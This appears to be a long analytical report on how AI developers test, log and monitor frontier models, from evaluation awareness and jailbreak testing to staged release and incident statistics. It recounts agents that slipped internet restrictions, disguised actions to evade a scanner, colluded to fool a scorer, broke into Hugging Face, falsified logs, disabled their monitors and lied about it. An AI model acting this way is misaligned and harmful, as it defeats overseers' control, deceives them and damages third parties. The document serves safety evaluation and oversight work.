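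A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic looked for signs of this in a model's internal activity. It found them in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also calls the rate of such awareness significant and says that the model does not always put it into words.

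The rate at which models' choices are linked to awareness of a test appears to be rising. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the Mythos 5.2 system card, for which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed audit transcripts. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection, because readers cannot tell from the 43% alone whether to trust the other results less, or by how much.

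Recognizing a test could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would in real use. In joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took fewer covert actions when researchers introduced reasoning about being tested, and more when researchers suppressed it. But when Anthropic replayed one of its cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed it was real. Even so, a model that behaves this way would be dangerous whenever it mistook a real network for a simulation.

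METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed with much of it, but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. METR suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

### Which claims must then be narrowed

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. It is measured separately for each behaviour, so a model may have a large differential for deception and none for arithmetic. It doesn't depend on why the model acts differently. The AI Security Institute, for example, found a 24-point gap in measured flattery depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

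Evaluators have to measure a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary use separately, because an average across both can't show the difference between them, however many results it includes. If one model behaves well in every test but never in ordinary use, and another behaves well half the time in both, each scores 50% when the two settings are weighted equally, although only the first is deceiving its evaluators.

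In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real use. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 and the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The claim then fails, even though the test result was only half the 10% safety limit. Any suppression of more than 5 points would make the claim false.

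How much a developer must give up depends on the form of the claim.

| Claim | What survives if behaviour differs between tests and use |
|---|---|
| "The model can do this" | The claim stands for the tested conditions, but gives no rate for real use |
| "It does this in use no more often than in our test" | The claim stands only with evidence that the test brings out the behaviour at least as often as ordinary use does |
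| "It does this in 5% of real tasks" | The developer has to replace the figure with a range, or with an upper or lower bound if the direction of the gap is known |
| "It does this in under 10% of real tasks" | The developer has to withdraw the claim for real use if the gap is large enough to cross the limit |
| Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | The claim counts as weakened until somebody finds out more |

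Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate of using things outside its sandbox applies only to the scenarios tested. If the tests suppressed the behaviour by even 2 percentage points, a claim that the rate in real use is below 5% would be wrong. But Anthropic built the scenarios to elicit this behaviour, and ordinary tasks seldom require leaving the sandbox, so the real rate could easily be lower than 3.1%, though the test alone can't establish that.

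To estimate the gap, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that repeats the tasks in a form that looks like ordinary use. People try to tell the two versions apart without being told which is which, and the auditors remove suspicious features one at a time to see which affect the model's behaviour. The audit report then gives the original claim alongside the narrower one that the evidence supports, with the model version, the tools and the number of samples.

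This is a sound design, but so far Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied it only to published accounts of past incidents. They also acknowledge that a model may notice features that people miss, and that some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use. Anthropic has been trying to make its scenarios more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts, as Business Standard reports, but it also intends to keep parallel arguments for safety. That seems wise, because if a developer's whole argument depended on the model not noticing the test, it would fail once the model did notice.

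### Refusals, single prompts and the strength of safeguards

Safeguard tests should examine the complete system that people will use. The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends testing the underlying model as well, since the difference in results shows how much the safeguards contribute. It also recommends testing both ordinary use and deliberate attacks. These tests show whether a filter can be beaten and whether it wrongly blocks ordinary requests, such as a nurse's question about a safe dose.

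Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Under this definition, evaluators ask "did the model do the right thing?" for each input rather than count refusals, although refusals are easy to count. The paper points out that harm can follow from a request meant harmlessly, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, as well as from a request for instructions on self-harm.

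Refusing can be the wrong response. A model that declines every conversation about suicide would have a perfect refusal rate but fail people who need support or a way to reach human help. In biology and cybersecurity, according to Ryan's account of the paper, Anthropic wants models to engage with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. Evaluators need to measure harmful answers and needless refusals together, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other.

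Tests that use single prompts can miss harmful intent that only becomes clear over several messages. Business Standard describes an example from the paper in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each message looks harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its responses is inappropriate.

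A model's failure rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per prompt or per conversation. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, independently, it will fail 2% of single-prompt tests and about 33% of twenty-turn conversations. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so the chance may rise as the conversation goes on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 models by the security vendor Cisco, in which single-prompt results did not even rank the models reliably.

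Averages across subjects can also hide a weakness. In single-prompt tests, Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons would find that improvement encouraging, but one selling the model to governments should probably examine surveillance most closely.

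Many developers have another AI model grade the conversations, since people can't read them all. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has cautioned that such a judge may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning. If training then rewards warnings, the tested model's score will rise while its answers remain just as harmful. Human experts should therefore grade a sample, and developers should report how often the judge disagrees with them, separately for harmful and harmless answers.

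Anthropic also distinguishes observing behaviour from testing what caused it. Before claiming that a new filter made an assistant safer, a developer should run comparable conversations with the filter on and off, keeping everything else the same. Comparing this month's assistant with last month's is not enough, because the underlying model may also have changed.

The result most likely to stop a release is a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that works on many dangerous requests and is easy for others to copy. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but the company still made the cyber filters temporarily more cautious, accepting that they would block more harmless requests while it worked on their accuracy. Finding no jailbreak is weak evidence unless testers searched hard, so the report should state how many people attacked the system, for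 how long, and what skills and rewards they had.

### The risk that remains

The developer has to work out the remaining risk from the other evidence, threat by threat, because no test measures it directly. Anthropic arranges its risk reports this way. For example, the part on novel chemical and biological weapons covers the threat model, then the models' use, capabilities and behaviour, then the protections, and ends with an overall assessment.

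A made-up case shows how uncertain an estimate of harm can be. Suppose 1,000 people a year seriously try to misuse a model for one kind of attack, the safeguards let 1% of them through, and the model's help raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the 1% rate of getting past the safeguards comes from 2 successes in 200 test attacks, its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the model could add anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 successful attacks a year. This thirtyfold range reflects uncertainty in only that rate, and the other two figures are usually much less certain.

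Developers mostly describe the risk of catastrophes that have never happened in words rather than numbers. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. This was reasonable, but an outsider can't tell how far apart the two levels are, or how many more such incidents would raise the assessment to "moderate".

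*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim based on evaluations. A developer might assume, for example, that its testers are at least as skilled as likely attackers, or that the model did not underperform on purpose. Stating these assumptions would make the claim easier to check. If a later incident shows that one of them was wrong, everybody can see which conclusions must be withdrawn.

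The remaining risk also includes whatever the tests did not cover. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Developers therefore have reason to start with a small release that they can reverse, and to keep watching for harms too rare to appear in tests.

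### Evidence for each claim in a release decision

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Reason to narrow or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| "Even without safeguards, the model can't do this." | Full-effort tests on a version that rarely refuses, with an attacker's tools and enough runs to rule out a worrying success rate | One confirmed success, or signs of deliberate underperformance |
| "It gives novices little extra help." | A randomised trial against internet access alone, large enough to detect an increase that would matter | The interval includes such an increase, or the trial used much weaker models |
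| "The agent rarely exceeds its permissions." | Scenarios with the same tools and instructions as in use, and a written definition of a violation | Users will give different instructions, or training closely resembled the test |
| "It will behave in use as it did in the tests." | The same tasks in test-like and ordinary form, with the difference reported for each behaviour | The difference could carry the real rate past the limit, or nobody has measured it |
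| "The safeguards stop misuse." | Long, adaptive attacks on the complete system, with human experts checking the grades | Testers used only single prompts, or counted only refusals |
| "The safeguards don't obstruct legitimate users." | Harmless and borderline requests, graded on whether the answer was appropriate | The filters have become stricter since the test |
| "This model is safer than the last one." | The same tests, settings and graders for both, with an interval for the difference | The interval includes no change, or the result got worse on a severe harm |
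| "The remaining risk is acceptable." | A written argument for each threat that combines the evidence above and states its assumptions | An incident or new test contradicts an assumption |

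## What to record during internal use and limited release

Deployment begins when a developer's own staff start using a model for their work. An engineer might give a coding agent a task in the evening, along with access to the company's code, internal messages and spare computers, and read the result the next morning. No tester chose the task or made the environment safe, and a mistake can damage real files.

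Staff use of a model is unusually easy to learn from. Employees can explain what they meant by an instruction, and the developer can keep complete transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, without the privacy limits that apply to customers' conversations. The developer gets this benefit only if it decides what to record before the work starts.

### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

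OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes some employees' use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused its use.

This model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it published them on GitHub. Its task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it followed the contest's rules, which asked for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

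In another task, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. Each action could look acceptable by itself, though nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

The length of the work probably explains much of what the tests missed. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once per 1,000 hours on average. That is once in 6,000 ten-minute test tasks, so a test with 500 of these tasks has a 92% chance of showing no violations. In 20-hour sessions, the agent will break a rule in about one session in 50. The real difference may be larger, because an agent that needs an hour to find a weakness can't find it in ten minutes.

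Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, which its models had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened.
- It made it easier for users to inspect a session and see when the monitor had stepped in.

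OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

The replay was a sensible check, but it is weak evidence about new situations because the same incidents had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI also gave no counts and didn't say how much the model had worked since its return. Its severity ratings are debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out. A log should record what happened and what would have happened if the action had worked.

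### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff found evidence that other agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows how much information the company had before then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents in a shared software store |
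| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents are exchanging messages; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
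| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stolen credentials and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. It asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

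By early July, several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem, but the company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI needed someone to connect the May observation, the June alert and the July outage, and to have the authority to stop the tests, which more logging would not have provided. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and is now writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause the work.

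The shutdown also revealed a gap in the records. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the responsible family of research models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI had to shut down another checkpoint from that family. A developer needs a current list of which checkpoints are running, where, and with what access.

### How investigators reconstructed the incident

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They relied mainly on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700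 had joined the attack.

The transcripts were especially useful for working out why the agents tried to cheat, which a list of the files they opened would hardly have settled. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find the test's solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent that.

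The records had several defects, which other developers could avoid:

- **Missing times.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's work, partly because resets had erased it. The investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
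- **Falsified entries.** In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log show false results for some actions. The cases found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones may have escaped notice.
- **A late copy.** OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access again. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not exclude it.

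OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators revised their report substantially because of the larger set. A search for known signs of an attack tends to find what the searchers already suspect, so investigators should also get records chosen by a broad rule.

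Even so, nobody could read all of this in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in them. The main sequence of events seems well established, because OpenAI's report and the outside review largely agree on it. The finer judgements about motives and coordination are less certain. The review also did not cover how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the evidence on that comes from the company.

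### Monitoring the tests themselves

OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used coding agents, and less during research work. But the cybersecurity tests arguably needed closer monitoring than ordinary staff use, because they combined a very persistent model with reduced safeguards and tasks about breaking into software.

A developer can monitor such a test without affecting its score by using a monitor that only reads the transcript and alerts a person. Unlike a filter, this kind of monitor affects the score only if somebody stops the run. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, and when an alert reached its staff in June, the test continued.

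A developer can easily list the tasks that no model ever solves, then remove them or watch runs on them more closely. In OpenAI's internal runs, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

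The configuration matters as well. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' coding agents get, and the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This is encouraging for customers, but it also means a developer can't treat a low incident rate in its products as evidence that its research tests are safe.

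### What to log

The Decoder lists questions that METR wants incident investigations to answer, such as which models took part, which safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed. Developers can answer them only if they kept the right records beforehand.

| Record | What to write down | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request, later instructions, and whether the task was possible | Whether the agent misbehaved or the request was unclear |
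| Configuration and permissions | Checkpoint, tools, safeguards, accounts, and who granted access | Which permissions to remove |
| Actions and reasoning | Every action with its exact time, and the reasoning before it | What happened and why |
| Unauthorised actions | The limit crossed, the actual harm and the possible harm | Whether to pause use |
| Near misses | Attempts that failed, and what stopped them | Which safeguards the developer depends on |
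| Human corrections | Refused requests, stopped sessions and repaired work | What to train or explain better |
| Amount of use | Hours, sessions and actions, by type of task | How often problems occur |
| Monitoring coverage | Which work the monitor read, and its success on planted violations | How far to trust a low count |

Near misses need their own entry because official definitions may leave them out. In October 2026 three US government bodies published voluntary practices for "control incidents" during training and testing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes these incidents as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, so an attempt that the controls stopped might not count.

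The developer should also record the monitor's flags separately from confirmed violations. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, explains that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. If a company counts flags as violations, a more sensitive monitor will make the model look worse even if its behavior hasn't changed.

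Monitoring coverage is easy to leave out of the record. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two agents doing coding work inside OpenAI weakened their own monitoring in October 2026, and one wrongly denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

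Suppose agents work 10,000 hours in a month, the monitor covers 8,000 of them, and staff confirm four violations. The rate is 0.5 per 1,000 monitored hours. If the monitor catches 80% of the violations that testers plant, the true rate in those hours is probably closer to 0.6. The rate in the other 2,000 hours is unknown, and it would be rash to assume that it was similar, because an agent may have had a reason to avoid the monitor.

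Human corrections can mislead in the same way. If employees approve 999 of 1,000 requests for extra access, the agent may be making reasonable requests, or people may have stopped reading them. The developer can find out which by planting a few requests that nobody should approve.

Logs should be stored where the agents can't change them, and staff should correct them by adding dated notes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same point about public accounts of the incident, because a dated correction preserves what each company knew at the time. Outside assessors need the logs too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will get access to flagged behaviours and records of interventions at OpenAI.

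### California's law and its lawsuit

Most legal duties begin when a model reaches outside users, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also covers internal use. As enacted in 2025, the Act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give it in writing.

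The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer could therefore send an accurate summary that mentions few of the events in its log. The summary is useful to the state mainly if it explains what the smaller events imply about larger ones.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri,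 replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

California's complaint against OpenAI refers to more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. The figure can't show whether OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that looks harder will find more cases. If courts and journalists compare raw counts, developers will have a reason to look less. Reporting the amount of use and the monitoring coverage alongside the count would reduce that problem.

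### Widening access in steps

After its staff have used a model, a developer can give small groups of outsiders access and decide after each step whether to continue. The limited release of GPT-6 Astra's cyber features is a good example, because a tool that helps a hospital's security team find weaknesses could also help a criminal find them.

A small group of vetted security teams can teach OpenAI things that its own staff can't, partly because the teams' networks contain old and badly documented software. The teams can report whether the agent stays within the systems that a client has authorised, and whether the filters obstruct legitimate work. Their use also shows whether OpenAI's reviewers can keep up with the alerts. But vetting is meant to exclude criminals, so a limited release without incidents is mostly evidence about accidents. To learn about misuse, OpenAI still needs people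 who deliberately attack the filters and the vetting process.

The table shows how a developer could set criteria for such features. The steps and numbers are invented and are not OpenAI's.

| Who has access | Widen access when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own security staff | The agents complete 3,000 monitored tasks with no serious action outside the authorised systems | Such an action occurs, or the monitor stops working unnoticed |
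| 20 vetted organisations | They complete 10,000 tasks within an agreed incident rate, and hired attackers fail to get an account | An agent enters a system that the client did not authorise, or an outsider uses a tester's account |
| 200 vetted organisations | Results hold across different kinds of organisation, and staff can cut off access within an hour in a drill | Criminals use the features, or alerts arrive faster than people can review them |
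| The public, with advanced requests blocked | No further step | Somebody publishes an easy way around the block |

A clean record at one step limits how bad the next could be, but perhaps by less than people expect. If an agent did something serious in one task out of 1,000, it would still get through 3,000 independent tasks without an incident about 5% of the time. After 3,000 clean tasks, a rate of one in 1,000 is only just implausible, and at that rate the next 10,000 tasks would produce ten serious incidents on average. If the developer could not accept ten, it should widen access more slowly or collect more evidence first. Tasks by connected agents may not be independent, so 3,000 of them would provide weaker evidence. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents misbehaved together because they could exchange messages.

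The criteria for reducing access to a model should be easier to meet than those for widening it. One serious incident can be enough to justify reducing access, while widening it requires thousands of uneventful tasks. The developer should write down both sets of criteria before the step begins, because customers will soon depend on the features and object to losing them.

The developer also needs criteria for restarting after a pause. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after blocking the known routes agents had used to take over the software store. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. The repair had closed specific weaknesses, but the agents were still looking for others. Before restarting, the developer should run the same model in a fully isolated copy of the environment and check whether it still tries to get out.

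## What to collect once a model is in general use

After general release, the developer no longer chooses who uses the model or what they ask of it. Millions of people will run into faults too rare for tests to catch, use the model for jobs nobody planned for, and change their habits in response to it. For example, no tester has had the experience of confiding in an assistant every evening for a year.

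### Failures too rare for tests

Suppose testers run 3,000 tests of an assistant and see no failures. As in the limited-release example, the upper 95% bound on the true failure rate is 0.1%, because at that rate 3,000 tests would produce no failures only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who have not yet seen a given complication. After n operations without one, for n above 30, they can take 3/n as the upper 95% bound.

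At 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures daily. The real number may be far lower. A model that fails once in a million uses would fail about 10 times a day and would pass all 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so we couldn't distinguish the two models from these tests. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, as many as the model's uses in three days.

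Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the shortcut holds for independent trials. If the testers asked 30 questions 100 times each, and each question either always or never triggers the fault, they have effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

The assumption that the tests resemble real use is even more important. Suppose all 3,000 tests were short conversations, while a tenth of real conversations are long and 2% of the long ones go wrong. There would then be 20,000 failures a day, twice the supposed maximum. There is good evidence that conventional tests look quite different from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a model sorted transcripts into tests and real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts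 from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations.

When tests turn up failures, evaluators can estimate how many will occur in use by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes. The study collected an average of 100 answers from each model to each of 90 prompts, because a model may handle a prompt well once and badly the next time. How the models compared depended on what counted as a failure, for instance whether gibberish did. The estimate also requires test prompts that are typical of real traffic, and prompts chosen to provoke failures usually aren't.

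### How to obtain each kind of information

A developer can sample conversations at random, remove identifying details and have a second model grade them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used automated graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders flagged 12.6 answers per 100,000 for "emotional reliance" with GPT-5.2 and 32.1 with GPT-5.4. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 3,000 answers would contain only about one flagged answer, so a test that small would hardly show the rise.

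The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and products that other companies build on the models. People may well choose a temporary chat for subjects where a bad answer would hurt them most.

A sample can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled items from GPT-5.4's use for new kinds and found none. They calculated that the search would probably have found any kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, assuming it always catches a kind that appears ten times in the sample. At 10 million answers a day, a kind just below that rate could still occur almost 300 times daily without having been discovered.

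**Privacy-preserving summaries.** Anthropic's tool Clio reports patterns across many conversations, so people can learn what a model is used for without reading the conversations themselves. These summaries leave out detail. Rao and colleagues note in their review that Clio can't definitively establish what users intended, and that its findings may not hold for other companies' products. Summaries are also a poor way to find small groups. If a developer publishes only topics that at least 1,000 people raised, a dozen criminals working together won't appear.

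**Misuse investigations.** To find those criminals, the developer needs staff who follow up individual leads, such as an account that repeatedly triggers a filter, and look for connected accounts. Investigators choose cases that look suspicious, so the number of cases can't show how common misuse is. A random sample gives a better estimate. In OpenAI's sample, disallowed answers about violent wrongdoing fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But this rate doesn't show whether the people asking were novelists, bored teenagers or somebody planning an attack. The developer needs both methods and should keep their results separate.

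**User reports.** Reports are easy to collect and sometimes describe harm that never appears in a transcript, such as what happened after a user followed bad advice. But few people send them. Participants in NIST's workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or to answer only when unhappy. If 10,000 people get a bad answer and one in 200 reports it, the developer receives 50 reports. If making the report button easier to find raises that rate to one in 100, the developer receives 100 reports, although the model is no worse.

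Users also can't report what they don't notice. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models sometimes used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and with GPT-5.4 it happened in about 35 of every 100,000 answers. A user who sees a correct sum and what looks like a search has no reason to report a problem.

**Incident databases.** Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect cases from many companies, which helps developers learn from competitors' accidents. Each has its own criteria for inclusion. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a strange chatbot reply to a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than a thousand slightly wrong tax calculations.

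**Data from businesses that build on the model.** A company that puts a model into a banking app knows what the app's customers ask, which answers its staff had to correct and how often customers gave up. The model's developer usually learns this only if the company passes it on, and contracts or privacy promises may forbid that. The company may also miss some of its employees' AI use, because they sometimes use AI services through personal accounts. A developer that wants this information should arrange in the contract to receive a few totals, such as monthly sessions, serious complaints and emergency shutdowns, without asking for the conversations.

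**Field studies and surveys.** To learn how a model affects people's work or health, researchers have to look beyond its answers. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, describe two kinds of field study. In a shadowing study, the system runs alongside normal work and evaluators assess its output, but nobody acts on it. In a user study, practitioners use the system and researchers examine how they use it. For a diagnostic tool in a hospital, Jabbour and colleagues suggest measuring what happens to patients, such as how many return to hospital, as well as diagnostic accuracy. Comparing wards with and without the tool could show whether doctors catch its mistakes. Surveys reach far more people, but they rely on people knowing how a tool has affected them.

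Researchers should decide how to measure harm before they see the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer answered that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk for every group. The two sides disagreed about which definition of fairness to apply, so more data of the same kind would not have settled the dispute.

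### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose a developer records 40 incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next, while sessions rise from 2 million to 6 million. The count has gone up by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million sessions. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, since the 95% intervals for the two rates (about 14 to 27 and about 8 to 13) don't overlap.

Both figures are useful. A hospital preparing for casualties needs the count, because 60 incidents harm more people than 40. Somebody who wants to know whether the product has become safer needs the rate, and may need to break it down further:

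| Type of use | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 38 incidents in 1 million sessions (38 per million) | 50 in 1.25 million (40 per million) |
| Chat | 2 in 1 million (2 per million) | 10 in 4.75 million (2.1 per million) |
| All use | 40 in 2 million (20 per million) | 60 in 6 million (10 per million) |

In this version of the example, neither product has become safer. The overall rate halved only because most of the new sessions were chat, where incidents are rare. Exposure should therefore include only use in which the event could have occurred. For deleted files, that means sessions in which the agent could delete files. Hours or actions are probably a better unit than sessions for agents that work for days.

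Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, show how data reported to regulators can mislead when used to evaluate self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and each "disengagement" from automated driving. People have used the figures to rank the companies, although the state's motor vehicle department says the reports are not meant for comparison. One company may test on empty suburban roads and another in city traffic. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and some activity in other states. Federal crash reports have different weaknesses. Several reports may describe the same crash, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and the data are not adjusted for distance driven.

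A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the benchmarks reflect similar roads and driving conditions, and the mileage data came from Waymo. Lin and colleagues call this the tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best data often has the most to gain from the result. They also cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe outcomes.

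Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting such data. It states what ability the claim concerns, the exposure, the conditions of use, how events come to be recorded, and who had access to the data and chose the comparison. Their position paper reports no new measurements, and nobody has yet shown that such contracts improve decisions. But its central argument hardly needs measurements, because the arithmetic above shows that a count alone can lead to the wrong conclusion.

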